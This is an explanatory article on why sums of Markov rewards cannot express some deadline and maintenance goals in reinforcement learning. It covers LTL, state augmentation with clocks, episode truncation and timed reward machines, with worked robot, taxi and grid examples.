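# Specifying deadlines and maintenance constraints that sums of rewards cannot express

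## Sequential decisions, reward sums and what it means to express a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. A designer states the goal by attaching a number, called a reward, to each step, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the sum of these rewards as large as possible on average. Many goals can be stated this way. Others concern the whole course of an episode, such as delivering a parcel within the hour or never letting a reactor's temperature leave its range. Whether a sum of rewards can express these goals depends on what information the reward may use and on what counts as expressing a goal.

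### A robot on six cells

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *The Fundamental Theorem*, from the RL Theory lecture notes, defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose, for example, that a cleaning robot moves on a floor of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, and its dock is at the bottom right. The cell between them is under water. The states are the cells, and the actions are the four directions. Every move works except in the water, where the wheels spin and any attempt to leave fails half the time. Once the robot reaches the dock, it stays there.

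A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if those choices depend only on the current state. The two stationary policies that matter here are the water route, which goes straight across the bottom row, and the dry route, which takes four steps to go up, along the top row and down into the dock. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy.

Now add a reward of 1 for the step that enters the dock and 0 for every other step. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course, uses much the same reward for a navigation task. It is a Markov reward, since the number depends only on the latest transition. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by the discount factor γ:

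return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the dry route earns rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 and so a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The water route returns 0.9 if the wheels grip at once, 0.81 after one failed attempt, 0.729 after two, and so on. The average of these returns, weighted by probability, is about 0.818. An agent that maximises expected return therefore drives through the water.

### The reward hypothesis and the convenience of sums

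The idea that this recipe covers every goal is known as the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. As quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood, without loss, as maximizing the average of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if Sutton is right, and John McCarthy is also right to define intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

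According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, and the field later came to take it for granted. Convenience was a large part of the reason. Abel and Ho (2026) remark in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that much of the history of rewards has little to do with what rewards can express and more to do with how easy they are to compute with.

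The ease comes from addition. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s under some policy. Everything after the first step is itself a discounted sum that starts from the next state, so the value splits in two:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. This is the Bellman equation. For the best achievable value, put in the action that makes the right-hand side largest. In the water cell the best action is to push on towards the dock, which gives V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, and hence V ≈ 0.909. One step earlier, at the start, the water route is worth 0.9 × 0.909 ≈ 0.818, as before. The best values for the whole floor are:

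| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bottom row | 0.82 (start) | 0.91 (water) | 0 (dock) |

An algorithm can find these numbers without listing trajectories. It starts with a guess of zero for every cell and applies the equation repeatedly. Its estimates for the water cell are then 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and so on, approaching 0.909. Each sweep over the cells multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer.

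The same equation shows why the agent needs no memory. The value of what follows depends only on the next state, so the best action in a cell is the same on every visit. Hence a finite MDP with a discounted Markov reward always has an optimal policy that is stationary and also deterministic, meaning it picks one action in each state. The lecture slides *Introduction and Basics of Markov Decision Process* credit the theorem to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, while Abel and colleagues trace it further back, to Richard Bellman and David Blackwell.

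The theorem requires an infinite horizon. He and Cevher (2024), in *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*, add that if the sum stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy may have to change with time. For example, a robot may benefit from a four-step detour early on, but not when it has only one step left.

### Deadlines and standing conditions in temporal logic

A deadline goal is the requirement that an event happen within a stated number of steps or amount of time. A maintenance constraint is the requirement that a condition hold at every step of an episode. Both are properties of a whole trajectory, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such properties. Engineers first used it to specify how a system should behave so that they could verify it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, build its formulas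 from simple statements about the current state, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and four operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ ("until"): φ becomes true at some point, and ψ stays true up to then.

Let *dock* mean that the robot is in the dock and *dry* that it is not in the water. Then F *dock* is the goal of docking eventually, with no deadline. The maintenance constraint "never enter the water" is G *dry*. The formula *dry* U *dock* means that the robot must dock and must stay dry until it does. Classic control problems also have short formulas. For example, Yang and colleagues write the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart as G *up*.

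LTL has no operator for "within four steps", so a deadline takes some spelling out. The robot has to be in the dock after one step, or two, or three, or four:

X *dock* ∨ XX *dock* ∨ XXX *dock* ∨ XXXX *dock*

where ∨ means "or". A constraint on an episode of fixed length needs a similar chain joined by "and". The chains grow with the horizon, and a condition that must hold for 100 steps takes 100 terms.

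Each formula is either true or false of a given trajectory, so a policy has a satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory it produces makes the formula true. For the four-step deadline, this probability is 1 on the dry route. The water route leaves three attempts to get out of the water, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. For G *dry*, the probability is 1 on the dry route and 0 on the water route. The dry route is therefore better on both goals, although the water route has the higher expected return.

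This shows only that one particular reward fails, and a penalty of 1 for entering the water would fix it. Calling a goal inexpressible is a much stronger claim, because it means that no reward would work.

### The best policy, or the whole ranking

The strength of that claim depends on what a reward has to get right. If it only has to make the desired policy optimal, a reward can express almost any goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a reward that works for any stationary deterministic policy: +1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accordingly find the question "rather trivial" in this form. Writing down such a reward also requires already knowing the policy.

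The other answer is that the reward must put all policies in the right order. For example, suppose the recipe is applied to the dry route and prescribes "right" for a robot that is in the water. The dry route then earns +1 at every step, and its return of 10 is correctly the highest. The plain water route makes one wrong move, at the start, so its return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Another policy follows the dry route for two steps and then turns down into the water. Its one wrong move comes later, so discounting reduces the penalty and its return is 8.38. The reward therefore ranks this policy above the plain water route, even though it meets the four-step deadline with probability 0.5, against 0.875 for the water route.

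The full order matters because learning algorithms seldom find the optimum in a complicated environment. Skalse and Abate give this as their main reason for requiring it, and Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same standard for the same reason. A more philosophical worry is that specifying only the best behaviour can leave out other preferences. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell. The task "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still all day, though most people who set the task would have a view on that.

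Abel, Dabney and colleagues allow a task to be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of trajectories can include deadlines. In their example, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. They prove that each of these three kinds of task includes one, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express.

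Still, matching the full order is a demanding test. A goal can fail it even when some reward has exactly the right optimum, so proving that no reward has the right optimum is a stronger negative result.

### Three senses of "cannot be expressed"

In the first sense, the reward lacks memory. No Markov reward on the given states works, but one does if the state also records a clock or a flag. Suppose the robot has four steps to dock and its wheels sometimes jam in the starting cell, which uses up a step. With four steps left, it should take the dry route. With three left, the dry route is too long, and the route through the water has a three in four chance of success once the wheels turn. The right action in the starting cell therefore depends on the time left. But any Markov reward on the six cells has a stationary optimal policy, and every stationary policy does worse on this deadline than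 one that also depends on the time left, so no such reward can make only the right behaviour optimal.

Rewards can express the deadline if the state includes both the cell and the number of steps used so far. Six cells and five step counts (0 to 4) make 30 states. If entering the dock by the fourth step earns a reward of 1, without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of docking on time. Yang and colleagues use a construction of this kind for any formula whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. A reward machine, a small automaton that reads events and selects the reward, stores memory in a similar way. The number of states grows with the deadline, so a deadline of 1,000 steps on the same floor needs 6,006 states.

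Suppose a designer assigns a number, called a utility, to each whole trajectory of finite length and wants the highest average utility. Bowling and colleagues show that a sum of rewards can always express this goal if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward at each step is the utility of the history so far minus the utility of the history one step earlier. When the rewards are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full trajectory, up to a constant. In general, such a reward requires a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent may be unable to compute it.

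In the second sense, no expected utility over trajectories fits the goal, so adding memory does not help. Satisfaction probability is an expected utility, with 1 for a trajectory that makes the formula true and 0 for any other, so a goal of maximising the chance of meeting a deadline or a constraint never fails in this way. A goal that puts a limit on that chance can fail. On the floor without jams, suppose the designer wants the robot to dock as quickly as possible on average, provided that it gets wet in at most 10% of runs. The water route takes three steps on average and the dry route four. If the robot chooses the water with probability *q* at the start, the designer's best choice is *q* = 0.1. But if *u* and *v* are the average utilities of wet and dry runs, the expected utility is *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*, which is a straight line in *q* and so is either flat or highest at 0 or 1. No choice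 of utilities makes 0.1 the only best value, because whether one more wet run is acceptable depends on how often the other runs get wet, and no single trajectory contains that information.

Skalse and Abate prove that, with discounted rewards and apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as the goal of maximising one return while keeping another at or above a minimum. Richer languages for such goals exist, but Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

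In the third sense, a goal such as F *dock* or G *dry* can be stated clearly but not learned with a guarantee. Yang and colleagues consider the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best possible, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that such a guarantee exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. The four-step deadline meets this condition. F *dock* and G *dry* do not, since a robot that has not docked yet may still dock, and a robot that has stayed dry so far may still get wet. If the step that decides success happens with a small unknown probability *p*, the agent may never see it during training, and the number of samples it needs grows without limit as *p*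 approaches zero. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so an algorithm may still learn G *dry* well on a particular floor, but no number of samples fixed in advance would be enough on all floors.

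## Reaching a goal by a fixed deadline

A Markov reward often cannot express a deadline because the state does not record the time. The robot with jamming wheels was one such case. In a smaller example, we can check every stationary policy by hand and see what happens when a designer tries to fix the problem by rewarding speed.

### Walk or shortcut

An agent has to reach a goal by step 4. It first arrives in a state *s* after either one or three steps, with equal probability, so it has either three steps left or one. In *s* it has two actions. "Walk" reaches the goal in exactly two steps, passing through a halfway state where the agent has no choice to make. "Shortcut" reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in *s*, where it can choose again.

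With three steps left, walking always succeeds. With one step left, walking always fails, so the agent should take the shortcut.

| Policy | Success with 3 steps left | Success with 1 step left | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always take the shortcut | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| Walk with 3 left, shortcut with 1 left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

No policy can beat 0.75, because an agent that arrives in *s* late has time for only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.5. One other policy also achieves 0.75. With three steps left, it tries the shortcut once and walks if that fails. But every policy that achieves 0.75 uses both actions in *s*, depending on the time.

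A stationary policy cannot do that. At best it can randomise, taking the shortcut with some fixed probability *p* on every visit to *s*. After a late arrival it then succeeds with probability *p*/2. After an early one it misses the deadline only if two shortcuts fail, which has probability (*p*/2)², and the last step fails as well, which has probability 1 − *p*/2. Overall,

success = ½ × *p*/2 + ½ × [1 − (*p*/2)²(1 − *p*/2)]

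This increases with *p* from 0.5 at *p* = 0 to 0.6875 at *p* = 1, so no stationary policy does better than 0.6875.

For any Markov reward on these states and any discount factor, the best action in *s* is the same on every visit, whether three steps are left or one. A reward can therefore make a 0.75 policy optimal only if walk and shortcut are equally good in *s*, but then every policy is optimal, including the one that always walks.

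With a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal, walking from *s* is worth γ and repeatedly trying the shortcut is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ), which is larger for every γ below 1, so the agent always takes the shortcut. With an undiscounted penalty of 1 per step, the agent has no preference, because walking takes two steps and repeatedly trying the shortcut takes two on average.

*Getting to school on time* (Braun, 2021) gives nearly the same example, except that a failed shortcut leads to a dead end. In that version, every stationary policy succeeds with probability exactly 0.5, while the best policy whose actions can depend on the time succeeds with probability 0.75.

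### "Sooner is better" is a different goal

Discounting cannot replace a deadline, although it encourages an agent to hurry, which tends to make it arrive on time. An agent that values arriving soon ranks risky options differently from one that values arriving by the deadline, and no discount factor makes the two rankings agree.

Suppose the deadline is step 5. Arriving at step 5 for certain should beat arriving at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. A reward of 1 for arriving at step *n* is worth γⁿ⁻¹, so the discounted return gets this right only if

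γ⁴ > 0.9, which means γ > 0.974.

Arriving at step 5 with probability 0.5 (and otherwise never) should also beat arriving at step 6 for certain, because step 6 is too late. That requires

0.5γ⁴ > γ⁵, which means γ < 0.5.

No discount factor satisfies both. Under the deadline, reaching the goal at any step from 1 to 5 is equally good and reaching it at step 6 is worthless, but discounting reduces the reward by the same proportion at every step.

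Adding a fixed penalty for each step until the agent arrives doesn't help either. With discounting, the return for arriving at step *n* becomes a constant plus a positive multiple of γⁿ, and the return for never arriving is the constant alone, so every comparison has the same result as it did without the penalty.

Discounting can itself be seen as a deadline. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) cites a result, noted by Derman in 1970, that a discounted problem with no end is equivalent to an undiscounted one that stops at a random time. If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the chance that it is still running at step *n* is γⁿ⁻¹, so the discounted return is the probability of reaching the goal before the episode ends. Such an episode lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is about 38 steps for γ = 0.974 and two for γ = 0.5. Unlike the time left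 before a fixed deadline, the expected time remaining stays the same however long the agent has already spent, so a discounting agent doesn't need to track time.

A high discounted return is still some evidence that an agent reaches its goal on time. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses the discounted value of a goal to derive a lower bound on the probability of arriving within *n* steps. The bound holds because late arrivals can add only a little to that value. However, it can be weak. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.5 guarantees only that the chance of arriving within ten steps is at least 27%.

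Braun shows the effect of tuning the discount factor γ in a simulated frozen lake of 25 cells, where an agent has to reach a friend either by a safe path around the edge or across slippery ice next to traps. With γ = 1, the safe path is optimal. With γ = 0.9 the agent leaves it after two steps, with 0.75 after one, and with 0.6 at once. A lower factor therefore makes the agent take a faster but riskier route. However, the designer has to find the right setting by trial and error, and even the best setting gives the same policy at every time step. Braun still thinks that discounting may often be more practical, because exact solutions take more computation.

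Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor change over time. If the factor is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards, the discounted return equals the probability of arriving on time. However, their policies contain a separate rule for each time step, so they still depend on time even though the state doesn't include it.

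### Adding the time left

The standard fix, which worked for the robot's four-step deadline, is to add a clock to the state and give an undiscounted reward of 1 for arriving on time. Here the clock counts the steps left.

To find the best policy, start at the deadline and work backwards. Write W(*x*, *k*) for the highest probability of reaching the goal from state *x* with *k* steps left. At the goal, W is 1. Anywhere else with no steps left, W is 0. In all other cases,

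W(*x*, *k*) = the largest value, over all actions, of the expected W(*x*′, *k* − 1)

where *x*′ is the next state. This procedure is called backward induction. In the example it gives the following values for *s*:

| Steps left | Walk | Shortcut | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

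From the start, the agent reaches *s* with either three steps left or one, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, as it should be. The two actions tie with three steps left because the agent can try the shortcut once and still have time to walk.

The original problem has six states: the start, two waiting states for the longer delay, the state *s*, the halfway state and the goal. Pairing each state with the five possible values for the time left (0 to 4) gives 30 pairs, which adds 24 states. Most of these pairs can never occur, and only 13 can if the episode ends on reaching the goal.

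A clock is still far simpler than a reward that depends on the full history, which Abel and colleagues doubt is a reasonable target for learning. A single countdown is enough here because the deadline is measured from the start of the episode. Time limits measured from later events need clocks that restart.

Augmentation can also make learning slower. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples sufficient to learn a near-optimal policy grows as *H*⁴ in problems with a fixed horizon *H*. In discounted problems, it grows as the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which corresponds to the horizon. The extra factor of *H* arises because the environment may behave differently at every step. With a deadline, the environment often behaves the same throughout and only the best action changes, so *H*⁴ may be too pessimistic.

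If an agent sees that an action led from one cell to another with seven steps left, it can use the same observation to update its estimates for six steps left, or two. Daishi Harada proposed this in 1997, and Braun combined it with reward machines, which track progress through a task. In the hardest of Braun's tasks, the agent had to collect three ropes in order and then reach the friend, all within 15 steps. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates one estimate per step, needed about 500,000 steps before it earned any reward. Sharing each observation across all times and stages of the task produced good policies from far fewer steps, although each step then required up to 60 updates. The method fails if the environment itself changes with time, for example if ice melts.

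### Is the time limit part of the task?

Researchers usually stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out that if this time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit is there only to give the agent more varied experience, the agent should learn as if the episode had continued. It can do this by adding the estimated value of the last state to the rewards it has collected, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

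They compared three agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

- The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had enough time, and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50.
- The ordinary agent had no clock and treated the cutoff as a real ending. It headed for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time.

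The rewards were identical, so the difference comes entirely from how each agent treated the cutoff. A stationary policy would have been good enough on this grid, but the ordinary agent learned inaccurate estimates. Its estimate for each cell mixed cases where the episode was about to end with cases where it was not, so cells too far from a goal looked promising.

In another of their tasks, the agent needs a clock to act well. A driver behind a slow queue of cars has to reach an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in the queue advances the car with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the exit is one slot away and the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car in place. With one step left, overtaking is better because it reaches the exit with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. With two steps left, it is slightly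 better to stay in the queue for the first step and overtake on the second if necessary, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The agent with a clock learned to adapt to the time left, while agents without one settled on various fixed strategies that were worse.

Pardo and colleagues also added the time left to the input of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks. This improved performance and stability on several of them, most clearly without discounting, where the version not given the time left often broke down. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, the agent given the time left learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. That behavior is useless if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping. With partial-episode bootstrapping, by contrast, an agent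 trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million.

Standard software now distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of environments that signals "termination" when the agent reaches a final state and "truncation" when time runs out. Learning algorithms set the value of the future to zero after a termination but estimate it after a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the car can cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If it is a truncation, the car drives as though the race will continue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field, since treating a truncation as a termination corrupts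 the value estimates near every time limit.

A real deadline, by contrast, has to be a termination, and the state has to include the time remaining. If a designer enforces the step 4 deadline with Gymnasium's ordinary time limit, the library signals a truncation, and an agent still in *s* at step 4 gets credit for the chance of arriving later. The only penalty for arriving late is then the usual discount.

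### Maximising the chance of arriving in time

Transport researchers have studied this goal since at least 2006 as the "stochastic on-time arrival" problem: choose roads so as to maximise the probability of reaching a destination within a time budget. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, turns it into a reinforcement learning problem by adding the remaining budget to the state and paying 1 for arriving. Travel times are random and continuous, so the backward equation becomes

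W(*i*, *t*) = the largest value, over all neighbouring junctions *j*, of ∫₀ᵗ p(*w*) W(*j*, *t* − *w*) d*w*

where p(*w*) is the probability density of taking time *w* to drive from *i* to *j*.

Farhi trained an agent for 20 million episodes on a grid of 25 junctions. At the central junction, the learned policy takes a shorter but riskier route when fewer than about 17 units of time remain, and a longer, more reliable one otherwise. The value function also shows how much extra time helps: in one example, raising the time budget from 80 to 90 increases the probability of arriving in time from 0.36 to 0.84. With a neural network in place of a table, the method scaled to 3,600 junctions, where training took about 16.5 hours.

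The algorithm applies a discount factor of 0.99 per road, which works against the design's purpose. An eight-road route that is certain to be on time has a value of only about 0.92. The discount brings back some preference for arriving sooner and favours routes with fewer roads.

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, train one network to estimate the probability of reaching a goal within *h* steps, for many values of *h*. They prove that for optimal behaviour this probability never falls as *h* grows, though it can fall for a poor policy, which may waste the extra time. On a slippery lake with holes, the same trained agent took a direct, risky path when given six steps and a safer detour when given 24.

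They also argue that deadlines make the right action easier to learn. Suppose the goal is five steps away and a wrong first move adds two steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values of the right and wrong moves are 0.951 and 0.932, so a small error in the estimates can reverse their order. With a deadline of five steps, the probabilities of reaching the goal in time are 1 and 0. In experiments, their method reached the goal more often than a standard Q-learning baseline on a simulated car that can only turn gradually (86% against 51%) and on a robot hand (40% against 22%). The two methods performed about equally well at picking up and placing a block. These figures count any arrival during an episode, so they show that learning about deadlines helps an agent find the goal, but are weaker evidence that it arrives on time.

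For tasks with requirements beyond a deadline, *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (2023) combines the clock with an automaton that tracks the task, and removes actions that would make the chance of finishing in the remaining steps too low. The agent can then meet a required success probability in every episode, even while learning.

Several goals with separate deadlines create a scheduling problem. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) proves that if the goals stay still and travel is deterministic, some optimal policy visits them in a fixed order along shortest paths. Ten goals can be visited in 3.6 million orders. A common rule of thumb is to go first to the goal with the least slack (time to spare after travel), but this rule does not directly apply when movement is random or goals appear and disappear.

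### Agents on a real clock

All of these methods assume that the agent can read the time left and act on it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested this assumption with language models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5.1 negotiated a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up the time a person would take to say it. The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 97 of 300 when they also saw the time left at every turn. Their offers were about equally good in both conditions.

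The model could evidently negotiate, since at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal when the limit was a number of turns. But when the limit was an amount of time, two thirds failed even with a countdown. Adding the time to the state makes the right policy possible, but the agent still has to find it. Sehgal and colleagues found that verbal cues of urgency sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown, while instructions to keep track of time helped some models and hurt others. *AgentTime* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that access to the time is not enough.

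In real tasks, time also passes while an agent is thinking, but the clock in an MDP advances only once per action. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites the Gaia2 benchmark, where models did worse on time-sensitive tasks when they put more effort into reasoning.

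## Time limits between events in a taxi task, and the machines that track them

Some time limits start from events within an episode, such as the last move or the last delivery. *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such limits with a taxi on a small grid. The taxi has to pick up a passenger within 14 time units and take her to her destination, and should drive slowly because of heavy traffic.

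Every action takes one time unit, and the taxi may wait before it acts. Majumdar and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

- A move costs 50 if the taxi did not wait first and 10 if it did.
- Waiting costs 30 per time unit.
- Picking up the passenger earns 500, but only within the first 14 time units.
- Reaching the destination with her earns 800.

If the taxi waits in whole time units, a slow move costs 40 and takes two units, and a fast move costs 50 and takes one. So the taxi should drive slowly whenever it can do so and still meet the deadline.

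The environment's 500 states record the taxi's cell, the passenger's location and the destination, but not the time. In the standard version of the task, the taxi's starting cell varies. A taxi that starts six moves from the passenger can make all six slowly and pick her up at time 12 + 1 = 13. A taxi that starts eight moves away also passes through a cell six moves from her, but if it drives slowly from there, it picks her up at time 2 + 12 + 1 = 15 at the earliest, which is too late. The right speed in that cell depends on the time already used, so no Markov reward on the 500 states can make only the right behaviour optimal.

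### Reward machines

A reward machine can supply the missing memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them and a reward attached to each rule. (In the general version, each machine state selects a whole reward function.) At every step, a labelling function returns the set of events that occurred in the agent's latest transition. The machine reads these events, changes state if a rule applies, and outputs the reward.

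In their running example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office, no decoration | End | 1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. This reward is not Markov with respect to the cells alone, because the same step into the office earns 1 if the robot has fetched coffee and 0 if it hasn't.

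The reward becomes Markov again in the product of the machine and the environment, whose states are pairs (*s*, *u*) of an environment state and a machine state. When the robot moves from *s* to *s*′, the events determine the next machine state *u*′, so the machine adds no randomness of its own:

P((*s*′, *u*′) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) if the events move the machine from *u* to *u*′, and 0 otherwise.

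The product is an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm works on it. Its optimal policy depends only on the current pair of cell and machine state, so the robot can choose different actions in the same cell before and after it picks up the coffee.

A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine with more states can also distinguish between histories, to the extent that a finite automaton can. For example, it can reward the third visit to a shop, but it can't count an unlimited number of visits exactly. It can track a deadline, since it can count to 14 by entering a new state at every step.

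### From planning to reinforcement learning

Rewards that depend on history first appeared in planning, where the agent knows the environment's probabilities in advance. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced the non-Markovian reward decision process, an MDP in which the reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. They described the rewarded behaviour in a temporal logic whose formulas refer to the past, and translated the problem into an ordinary MDP.

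Camacho, Chen and colleagues report in *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* that this translation produced far too many states, and that a 1997 successor suited only one family of planning methods. Thiébaux and colleagues later developed a translation for heuristic search, along with software that allowed the first experimental comparisons.

In their 2017 method, Camacho, Chen and colleagues turned each formula into an automaton and stored the automaton's state in the MDP. One of their examples gives a reward of 100 for taking medication if lunch happens at the same time or earlier. A three-state automaton can track this condition. Each step of the original problem becomes three steps in the new one: the agent acts, the automaton updates, and the agent collects any reward. The horizon is therefore three times as long, and the new discount factor is the cube root of the old one. They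 proved that the translation preserves optimal and near-optimal solutions.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines for reinforcement learning in 2018. They argued that an agent may have to discover how its environment works, but someone has to program the reward, so there is little reason to hide that program from the agent. A year later, in *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the machines as a common format into which software could translate LTL, regular expressions and other languages, so that a single learning algorithm would serve them all.

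### Adding clocks

Counting time with machine states is clumsy, because every stage of the task needs a separate state for every tick. Timed automata, which Alur and Dill described in 1994, use clocks instead. All clocks advance at the same rate, and a rule can set any of them back to zero. The timed reward machines of Majumdar and colleagues add four things to an ordinary reward machine:

- A guard is a condition that compares a clock with a whole number, such as *y* ≤ 14. A rule applies only if its guard is true.
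- A reset sets chosen clocks to zero when a rule applies.
- A delay is a waiting time that the agent chooses together with its action. Waiting *d* units and then acting takes *d* + 1 units.
- A state reward, usually negative, accumulates while the agent waits.

The taxi machine has a clock *x* for the time since the last move and a clock *y* for the time since the start:

| Stage | Event | Guard | Reset | Reward |
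|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pickup | None | *x* > 1 | *x* | −10 |
| Before pickup | None | *x* ≤ 1 | *x* | −50 |
| Before pickup | Passenger picked up | *y* ≤ 14 | – | 500, next stage |
| After pickup | None | *x* > 1 | *x* | −10 |
| After pickup | None | *x* ≤ 1 | *x* | −50 |
| After pickup | At destination | – | – | 800, end |

*x* reaches 1 if the taxi moves without waiting and 2 if it waits one unit before moving, so the guards on *x* separate fast moves from slow ones.

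The product now has to include the clock values, and *y* could grow forever. However, the only guard on *y* compares it with 14, so the guard is false whether *y* is 15 or 40. It stays false until the clock is reset, which sets *y* to zero in both cases. The two values therefore lead to the same future, and the product can merge everything above 14 into one value, written ∞. That leaves 16 values for *y* (0 to 14 and ∞) and three for *x* (0, 1 and ∞). With 500 environment states and two unfinished stages, the product has 500 × 2 × 16 × 3 = 48,000 states, apart from those where the task is over.

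Merging works because guards compare clocks only with constants, and rewards depend on clock values only through those guards. It would fail if the taxi's fine were proportional to how late it picks up its passenger.

The same reasoning limits the delays. Shortening a very long wait to the largest constant in any guard does not change whether any later guard is satisfied. It can change the return, but Majumdar and colleagues prove that it never lowers the return if waiting is always penalized and the return from each decision onwards is positive.

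With whole time units, clocks shorten the description of a goal but do not make any new goal expressible. The constraint *y* ≤ 14 replaces a chain of states, much as it would replace a chain of "next" operators in LTL. There are finitely many combinations of stage and clock values, so an ordinary reward machine could use each one as a state, as long as it could also read the agent's delays.

### Two trajectories at a discount of 0.9

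Majumdar and colleagues use a smaller example to show how returns work when the agent can wait. The agent moves through four cells, from *s*₀ to *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Each unit of time spent waiting gives a reward of −2 in *s*₀, −1 in *s*₁ and −4 in *s*₂. A single clock *x* runs from the start and is never reset. Entering *s*₁ gives a reward of 5 if *x* > 2, and entering *s*₃ after that gives a reward of 10 if *x* > 5.

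The three moves take three units, so the agent has to wait for three more. At least two of these have to be in *s*₀, since otherwise it reaches *s*₁ too early. The first trajectory spends the third unit in *s*₁ and the second spends it in *s*₂:

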